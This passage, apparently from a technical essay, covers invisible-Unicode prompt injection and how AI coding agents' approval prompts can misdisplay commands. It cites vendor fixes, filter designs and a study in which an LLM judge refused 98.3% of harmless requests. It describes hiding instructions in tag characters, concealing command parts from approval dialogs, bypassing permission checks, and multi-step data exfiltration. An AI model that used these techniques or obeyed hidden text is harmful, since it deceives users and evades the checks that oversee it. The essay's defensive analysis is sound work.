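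A better argument for doing little is that filtering does not stop prompt injection. Microsoft (2025) points out that even a plain ASCII text file can contain a successful injection. Filtering has the narrower benefit of giving the person and the model the same text, which makes human review of a skill or an issue worthwhile again. Sourcegraph's quick fix suggests that filtering takes little work.

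### Tag characters in phishing email

The largest known use of tag characters by criminals was the phishing campaign that put them inside financial words. In a September report, Microsoft (2026) describes how a rule written to find hidden prompts in email uncovered the campaign. Each disguised word contained a single tag, the invisible copy of a space. Microsoft found no hidden instructions in the messages it sampled.

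The first version of the rule matched every Unicode tag character, so it kept catching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain these characters. After Microsoft exempted those emojis, the rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches stayed high on weekdays until 15 May and fell to almost none at weekends, a pattern typical of scheduled bulk mail. About 96% of the matches came from senders with names made of words such as "capital" and "boost".

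These are counts of messages, not of people who lost money, and they do not show that the trick worked. Other checks, such as the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tags. Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of an email and extract the words the recipient sees, so invisible characters do not affect the extracted text.

### Removing tags or all zero-width characters

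Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters before a filter searches an email or an AI assistant receives it. Many characters besides tags can carry hidden text, so it matters which ones are removed. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows that any two invisible characters are enough to encode any data. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) hides text in variation selectors attached to an emoji.

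| Filter | What still gets through | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the Tags block | Text in zero-width characters or variation selectors | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Remove all zero-width spaces, joiners and non-joiners | Text in tags or variation selectors | Persian and Sinhala spelling, and combined emoji |
| Remove tags outside the three flags, and long runs of any invisible characters | Short runs, and characters scattered through visible text | Very little |

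Removing the Tags block is the best first step, since ordinary text hardly ever needs these characters. An exemption for flag emoji has to match the exact sequences, or an attacker could put a black flag in front of a hidden message. Removing every zero-width character blocks another way to hide text but harms millions of readers, and Graves advises against it. A filter can instead look for the patterns that encodings produce. A Persian word may contain one non-joiner between two letters, but no language needs 96 zero-width characters in a row. Rehberger's scanner gives a serious warning for more than 10 consecutive tags, while a flag has only six. It also warns if a file has more than 100 scattered characters.

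If an agent that edits files receives a copy with the invisible characters removed and saves it, it may delete characters that the original needs. The agent should instead stop and report any suspicious run of invisible characters. It also has to check every file and web page that its tools return, because a filter on the user's message alone would miss hidden text there. Embrace The Red notes that many agents also filter the model's output, which can contain invisible characters too.

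Such filters cannot recognize an instruction after a program has decoded it into plain letters. Embrace The Red therefore suggests running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and data. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes that software treat decoded text as untrusted until the software has rechecked it. Under this proposal, a coding agent would need the same approval to run a command derived from decoded text as to run one from a stranger's web page.

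## Commands that AI coding agents show for approval

A coding agent may propose a harmful command because it has followed instructions in hidden text or misunderstood its task. An approval prompt protects the user only if it shows the command the shell will run. Several pieces of software handle the text, and each can change the command, the copy on the screen, or both.

### From the model's output to the shell

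Suppose a Persian-speaking developer keeps a list of recent changes in a file called `به‌روز.txt`. The filename uses the Persian word for "update", which contains an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C). The developer asks what is in the file, and the agent proposes `cat به‌روز.txt` to print it.

| Stage | What happens | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | The model writes a request to run the command, typically in JSON and often with a short description. | The JSON may contain the code `\u200c`, which the agent program converts into the invisible character. |
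| Hooks | Scripts that the user or a plugin has installed inspect the request. | A hook may rewrite the command. |
| Permission check | The agent program compares the command with rules that allow it, forbid it or require a question. | The check may divide the command in different places from the shell. |
| Building the prompt | The agent program adds a question, a description and the possible answers. | The program may escape, shorten or restyle the command, or replace it with a preview. |
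| Drawing the prompt | A terminal or editor displays the text. | The display may wrap lines, obey escape sequences, reorder right-to-left text or cut off what does not fit. |
| Answer | The person presses a key or clicks. | The answer may apply to a different prompt or create a lasting rule. |
| Execution | The agent program passes the command to the shell, perhaps inside a sandbox. | The shell replaces wildcards, variables and aliases with other text. |

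Even ordinary formatting can misrepresent a command. If a chat panel renders `ls __pycache__` as Markdown, it shows the folder's name in bold, without the underscores. If a narrow window wraps a long command, the second half can look like a separate command. Readers can also mistake a real line break for wrapping, although the shell normally treats the text after it as a new command.

### What vendors have corrected

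Researchers have found approval prompts that did not show the full command. Google fixed one such flaw in Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the terminal. Version 0.1.14 shows any command the agent tries to run and requires explicit approval for anything suspicious, according to ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool could've allowed hackers to exfiltrate data*. SC Media dates the fix to 25 July 2025, four weeks after the security company Tracebit reported the flaw.

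Anthropic fixed two related faults in Claude Code version 2.1.223, released on 6 August 2026. *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists them separately. Tabs or invisible characters could hide part of a command from the person reading the approval dialog, and part of a command could also escape the check against permission rules. Fixing only one fault would have left the other open. Ishikawa, whose company resells Anthropic's products, suggests that teams with lists of allowed commands prioritize this upgrade.

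Other corrections concern what the prompt shows in place of the command. Claude Code used to present `sed -i`, a command that edits a file directly, as a simulated file edit. According to Anthropic's changelog, a change on 22 October 2026 made it show the standard command prompt and run the command as written. Most people would find a preview easier to understand than a `sed` expression, but the real program may do something different from the simulation.

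A similar problem can affect proposed file changes. Git lets a project specify a converter that turns a file into more readable text before Git compares versions. Since 4 August, Claude Code has ignored these converters and used the files' raw content to display changes, so a project can no longer influence how the agent displays changes to its files.

Displaying a command accurately is of little use if the prompt registers the wrong answer. Claude Code 2.1.235, the subject of Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026), brought several security fixes for permissions. According to Anthropic's changelog for the same period, pressing an arrow key and Enter in quick succession now selects the option the user moved to, instead of the one highlighted before. On 1 October, Anthropic also changed the order of waiting prompts so that a new one no longer covers the one the user is reading.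 Version 0.223.4 of the code editor Zed fixed a more basic fault, in which permission options did not appear on terminal commands at all (Zed, 2026).

Some agents also add an explanation, sometimes written by a model. The release notes of Command Code, another coding agent, mention an improved prompt for Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to produce permission descriptions. A model's description may be wrong, and a person in a hurry may read only that. Gemini CLI 0.62.0, released on 30 September 2026, changed how it shows calls to tools connected through MCP, a protocol that links agents to outside services. Each call appears as a structured signature, separate from any explanation, according to Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes*. Claude Code 2.1.75 made a smaller change of this kind. When a hook asks for confirmation, the prompt now shows whether the hook came from the settings,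 a plugin or a skill, according to Anthropic.

These notes show that the vendors found the faults worth fixing, but not how many people approved a command they had not fully seen. Readers can rarely tell from a single changelog line how serious a fault was.

### Five ways to display one Persian file name

The Persian developer's folder also contains `بهروز.txt`, a file of notes about a colleague named Behrooz. Only the non-joiner distinguishes the two file names. The user asked for the list of changes, so the correct command contains the non-joiner.

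| Treatment | The prompt shows | The shell receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw display | `cat به‌روز.txt` | `cat به‌روز.txt` | The right file opens, but the names look different only if the display joins Arabic letters. |
| Removal on screen only | `cat بهروز.txt` | `cat به‌روز.txt` | The prompt names the notes about Behrooz, and the list of changes opens. |
| Visible escaping | `cat به\u200cروز.txt` | `cat به‌روز.txt` | The right file opens, and the reader can see what distinguishes its name. |
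| Removal before display and execution | `cat بهروز.txt` | `cat بهروز.txt` | The prompt is accurate, but the wrong file opens. |
| Refusal | An error that names the character | Nothing | No wrong file opens, but the user can't open the right one either. |

Removing invisible characters only from the displayed command creates a mismatch between what the developer sees and what runs. A programmer might add this step to prevent such mismatches, since it makes strange text look clean. But both file names look the same once the invisible characters are removed, so even a careful reader cannot tell from the screen which file the command will open. If the command were `rm`, which deletes files, the developer would agree to delete the notes about Behrooz and would lose the list of changes instead.

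Removing the character before both display and execution avoids this mismatch, but the agent no longer does what the user asked. If there were no file about Behrooz, the command would fail, and the agent might conclude that the list of changes did not exist.

The best way to handle characters with a legitimate use is to display them as visible escape codes. Commands hardly ever need raw control characters, so an agent can refuse commands that contain them. A programmer who wants bold text in a terminal, for example, can write the ESC character as a visible code, as in `printf '\033[1m'`. Since 5 October 2026, Claude Code has refused shell commands embedded in skills or custom commands if they contain raw control characters other than tabs and line breaks, and its error message shows where the characters are.

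Since 14 October, Anthropic's Claude Code has also withheld any skill or command whose file or folder name contains hidden, direction-changing or blank-like characters, until its author renames it. This prevents two skills from appearing to have the same name, but it presumably also affects correctly spelled Persian names. That is tolerable for a skill, which its author can rename once, but an agent that refused every Persian file name with a non-joiner would be useless for much ordinary work.

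### Requirements for a faithful prompt

An approval prompt should never display two different commands identically. Displaying the raw text breaks this rule because some characters are invisible or change how others appear. Escaping these characters solves the problem only if the program escapes all of them and ordinary text in a command can't look the same as an escape.

*fix(tui): escape control characters in tool call content*, a code change to the coding agent Crush, makes some hidden characters visible but misses others. It adds hexadecimal 2400 to the code of each basic control character, so ESC (U+001B) becomes U+241B, a small symbol made of the letters "ESC". This stops the terminal from acting on the character and leaves a visible trace. But the function doesn't change direction controls, the zero-width non-joiner, or 8-bit controls such as U+009B. A command that already contains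 the symbol U+241B would also look the same as one that contains a real ESC.

Backslash codes can avoid this ambiguity if the program doubles any backslash already in the command, so readers can distinguish the text `\u200c` from an escaped zero-width non-joiner. Claude Code's JSON output works this way. Since 26 October, it has written the delete character, 8-bit controls and Unicode's format characters as codes, and software that reads the JSON recovers the original values. In an approval prompt, doubled backslashes would clutter Windows file paths. A program could instead give its escapes a background colour that the command cannot produce, although copying the text would lose the colour.

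The notation also matters in right-to-left text. Vim's form for the non-joiner, `<200c>`, would split in the middle of the Persian file name. The bidirectional algorithm groups the digits with the right-to-left text before them, but not the letter c, so the screen would show "200" to the left of the first half of the word and "c" to the right of it. The form `\u200c` stays together because the letter u comes before the digits. A program that uses angle brackets can keep the code together by putting it in an isolate.

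Right-to-left text can make a command appear in a misleading order even without invisible characters, so escaping those characters does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent proposes to move a folder called کتاب ("book") into one called عکس ("photo"). In `mv کتاب عکس`, the two names form a single right-to-left run, so the destination appears next to `mv` and the source appears at the end. Someone reading the names from left to right will think the command moves the photo folder into the book folder. The approval prompt should display the parts of a command in the order they are stored, as Unicode's standard for source code recommends for programs.

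The prompt must also show the whole command or say how much is missing. An ellipsis alone doesn't tell the reader whether it stands for five characters or five hundred. A better prompt would state the number of hidden characters and lines and accept no approval until the person has opened the rest. Claude Code has moved in this direction:

- Since version 2.1.235, the option "don't ask again" has not appeared when the dialog cannot fully display the contents. The text of the dialog must also match what the permission would cover.
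- Since 30 October, a user looking through recently blocked actions has been unable to approve one that is not readable in full, even if the only reason is that the terminal window is too short.

The first rule limits the harm to one command when the view is partial. The second prevents the harm and would make sense for every approval prompt. Numbering the lines would also help, because only a real line break, not a wrapped line, would get a new number.

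Text from the model, a project or a website should be visibly separate from the approval prompt's own wording. Otherwise, a command or description could include a sentence such as "This command is safe", and the user might think it came from the agent program. A fixed border or margin can separate the two only if the program has already escaped the control characters that could draw over it. Anthropic applied the same principle to the command that Claude Code prints at the end of a session for resuming it. Since 14 October, that command has identified the session by its ID instead of its name, so nothing in the name can run when the user pastes the command.

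The program must execute exactly the string it displayed. The safest design finalizes the command after all hooks have run, then uses that one string for the permission check, the prompt and the shell. If anything changes the string later, the program must ask for approval again. Claude Code follows this rule in one unusual case, asking the user to confirm when a command contains pasted text that is no longer available and removing that text would change the command. Anthropic announced on 14 October that Claude Code checks input rewritten by hooks as strictly as the model's own input and denies the call if the tool rejects it. This prevents malformed requests, but a well-formed replacement can still differ from what the user read.

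Visible escaping makes the displayed command differ from the executed one, since the screen shows `\u200c` and the shell receives an invisible character. The difference is harmless if the notation is unambiguous, because each display then corresponds to only one command. In recent versions of Bash, an agent could remove the difference by writing the file name as `$'به\u200cروز.txt'`, which Bash turns into the correct name. The agent could then show and run the same visible characters, but it would have to rewrite the quotation marks correctly in every command, which is a new source of mistakes.

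### What the screen still leaves out

An approval prompt can show every character of a command and still not help the person understand it. An expert may need several minutes to understand a line that combines five programs and a search pattern. Escaping invisible characters also leaves lookalike letters in place, and escaping every non-English letter to expose them would make a Persian name unreadable.

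Short commands can be harder to judge than long ones. `make test` is easy to read, but `make` takes its instructions from a file in the project, and that file can run any program. If the agent edited the file earlier in the session, the person may have approved the edit without connecting it to the later test. The file can also change after the person approves the command but before it runs. An approval prompt could list the scripts that the command names directly and show whether the agent has changed them, although it could not trace every program those scripts start.

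The project's configuration isn't displayed either. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), a security advisory published in March, describes a flaw in Claude Code's startup. The program read its permission mode from settings files, including one supplied by the project, before deciding whether to ask if the user trusted the project. A stranger's project could therefore influence whether the question appeared.

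The wording of the question Claude Code asked in a new folder, whether the user trusted the files there, had also caused trouble. According to an Anthropic advisory in GitLab's database, the warning did not properly explain that "Yes, proceed" would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Every character of the warning was visible, so escaping would not have helped. Anthropic rewrote the warning.

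An approval prompt can show information that the command leaves out. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a command that seems to write inside the project may change a file elsewhere. Since 1 October, Claude Code has shown the real destination and waited for a person's answer when a shell command would write through a link supplied by the project to a sensitive file or a place outside the project. The destination is more useful than the exact spelling of the link to someone deciding whether to allow the command.

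People also tire of approval prompts. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that security fails if the person repeatedly approves dangerous requests without understanding them. Their solution includes a program that teaches users about the risks. Showing fewer prompts seems more promising, because even well-trained developers have limited patience for repeated prompts.

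Since 28 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code has started interactive sessions in "auto mode" unless the user has configured another mode. In auto mode, a classifier (software that judges whether an action is safe) reviews the agent's actions, so the user sees fewer approval prompts. This reduces fatigue, but the user now depends on the classifier's judgement, which may also be wrong.

### Sandboxes and rules that do not depend on reading

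A sandbox limits what a command can do regardless of how it looks. If it blocks access to the network and to files outside the project, that block also applies to a script that `make test` starts, a command in Base64 and a command full of invisible characters. After the 2025 flaw, Google said that its security model for Gemini CLI centred on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing", according to ITPro. But Google also corrected the way commands were displayed.

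Fixed rules can forbid particular actions without a sandbox. In auto mode, Claude Code 2.1.183 blocks several Git commands that discard unsaved work unless the user asked to discard it, according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*. A setting added on 30 October makes the file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working folders in every permission mode. Google has moved Gemini CLI's confirmations into a policy engine with detailed lists of allowed shell commands, according to its *Gemini CLI changelog*.

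Approval rules work only if the software parses the command correctly. OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) describes a parsing error that let untrusted commands run in Claude Code without a confirmation prompt. Users can also write rules that are broader than they realize. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) gives the example `Bash(git * main)`, where the asterisk also matches options placed before Git's subcommand. That version warns about such rules at startup and always asks for approval if a command ends with an unfinished `&&` or `||`. A program that cannot parse a command with confidence should ask or refuse by default.

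Hegelich and colleagues tested fixed rules against a language model acting as a judge. They used 252 prepared cases, 120 of them harmless requests of the kind a programmer would make:

| Method | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden text patterns | 43.9% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 98.3% |
| Fixed rules at the point where programs use files, processes and the network | 93.9% | 0% |

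The judge stopped every attack by refusing almost everything. The fixed rules were also roughly 4,500 times faster, taking about 31.5 microseconds for a typical decision, compared with 142.3 milliseconds for the judge. Hegelich and colleagues later reported 100% for the rules after an audit, but the 93.9% is a better guide to new attacks because it comes from cases they had not used to fit the rules.

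The comparison is only weak evidence against classifiers, because the judge was qwen3:4b, a small model running on a local computer, and vendors can use larger systems. Hegelich and colleagues also designed both the rules and the test cases. No refusals in 120 harmless requests is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3%.

Hegelich and colleagues' second test suggests that any method that checks one command at a time, including human approval, can miss attacks spread over several steps. The test used 12 attacks of five steps each. Even an idealized policy that judged every step separately missed four of them, because each step was acceptable by itself. For example, an agent may read a password file in one step and send a report to a website in another. A person who approves the second command won't see that the report contains the password.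 Their system therefore records where data came from as it moves between files and tools.

Sandboxes also have gaps. According to Anthropic, one Claude Code release fixed a fault that let commands run outside the sandbox without a permission prompt. Users can also open gaps deliberately with a setting from 20 October that lets programs such as the Chromium browser work inside the Linux sandbox. Anthropic warns in its changelog that the setting allows commands to get around the sandbox's file protections. A sandbox also can't distinguish wanted from unwanted changes inside the area it leaves open, so it would let an agent delete the Persian developer's list of changes as readily as a temporary file.

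The case for relying mainly on sandboxes and fixed rules is still strong, because they cover scripts and configuration that no prompt can display and aren't affected by fatigue. Human approval works best for the few actions that can't be settled by a fixed rule, such as deleting work or sending data to a new website. Some actions also run without a prompt. Since 9 November, for example, plugins called mods have been able to make tool calls in Claude Code without one, even if the user has set a rule to ask. Rules that forbid an action still apply to those calls.

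An agent with a good sandbox would not need to ask before printing `به‌روز.txt`, since reading a project file changes nothing. It would ask before a command left the sandbox. The prompt could then show the complete, escaped command and the specific permission it needs, such as writing to a named folder or contacting a named website. That permission is easier for most people to judge than the command, and the sandbox can enforce it even if they misread the command.
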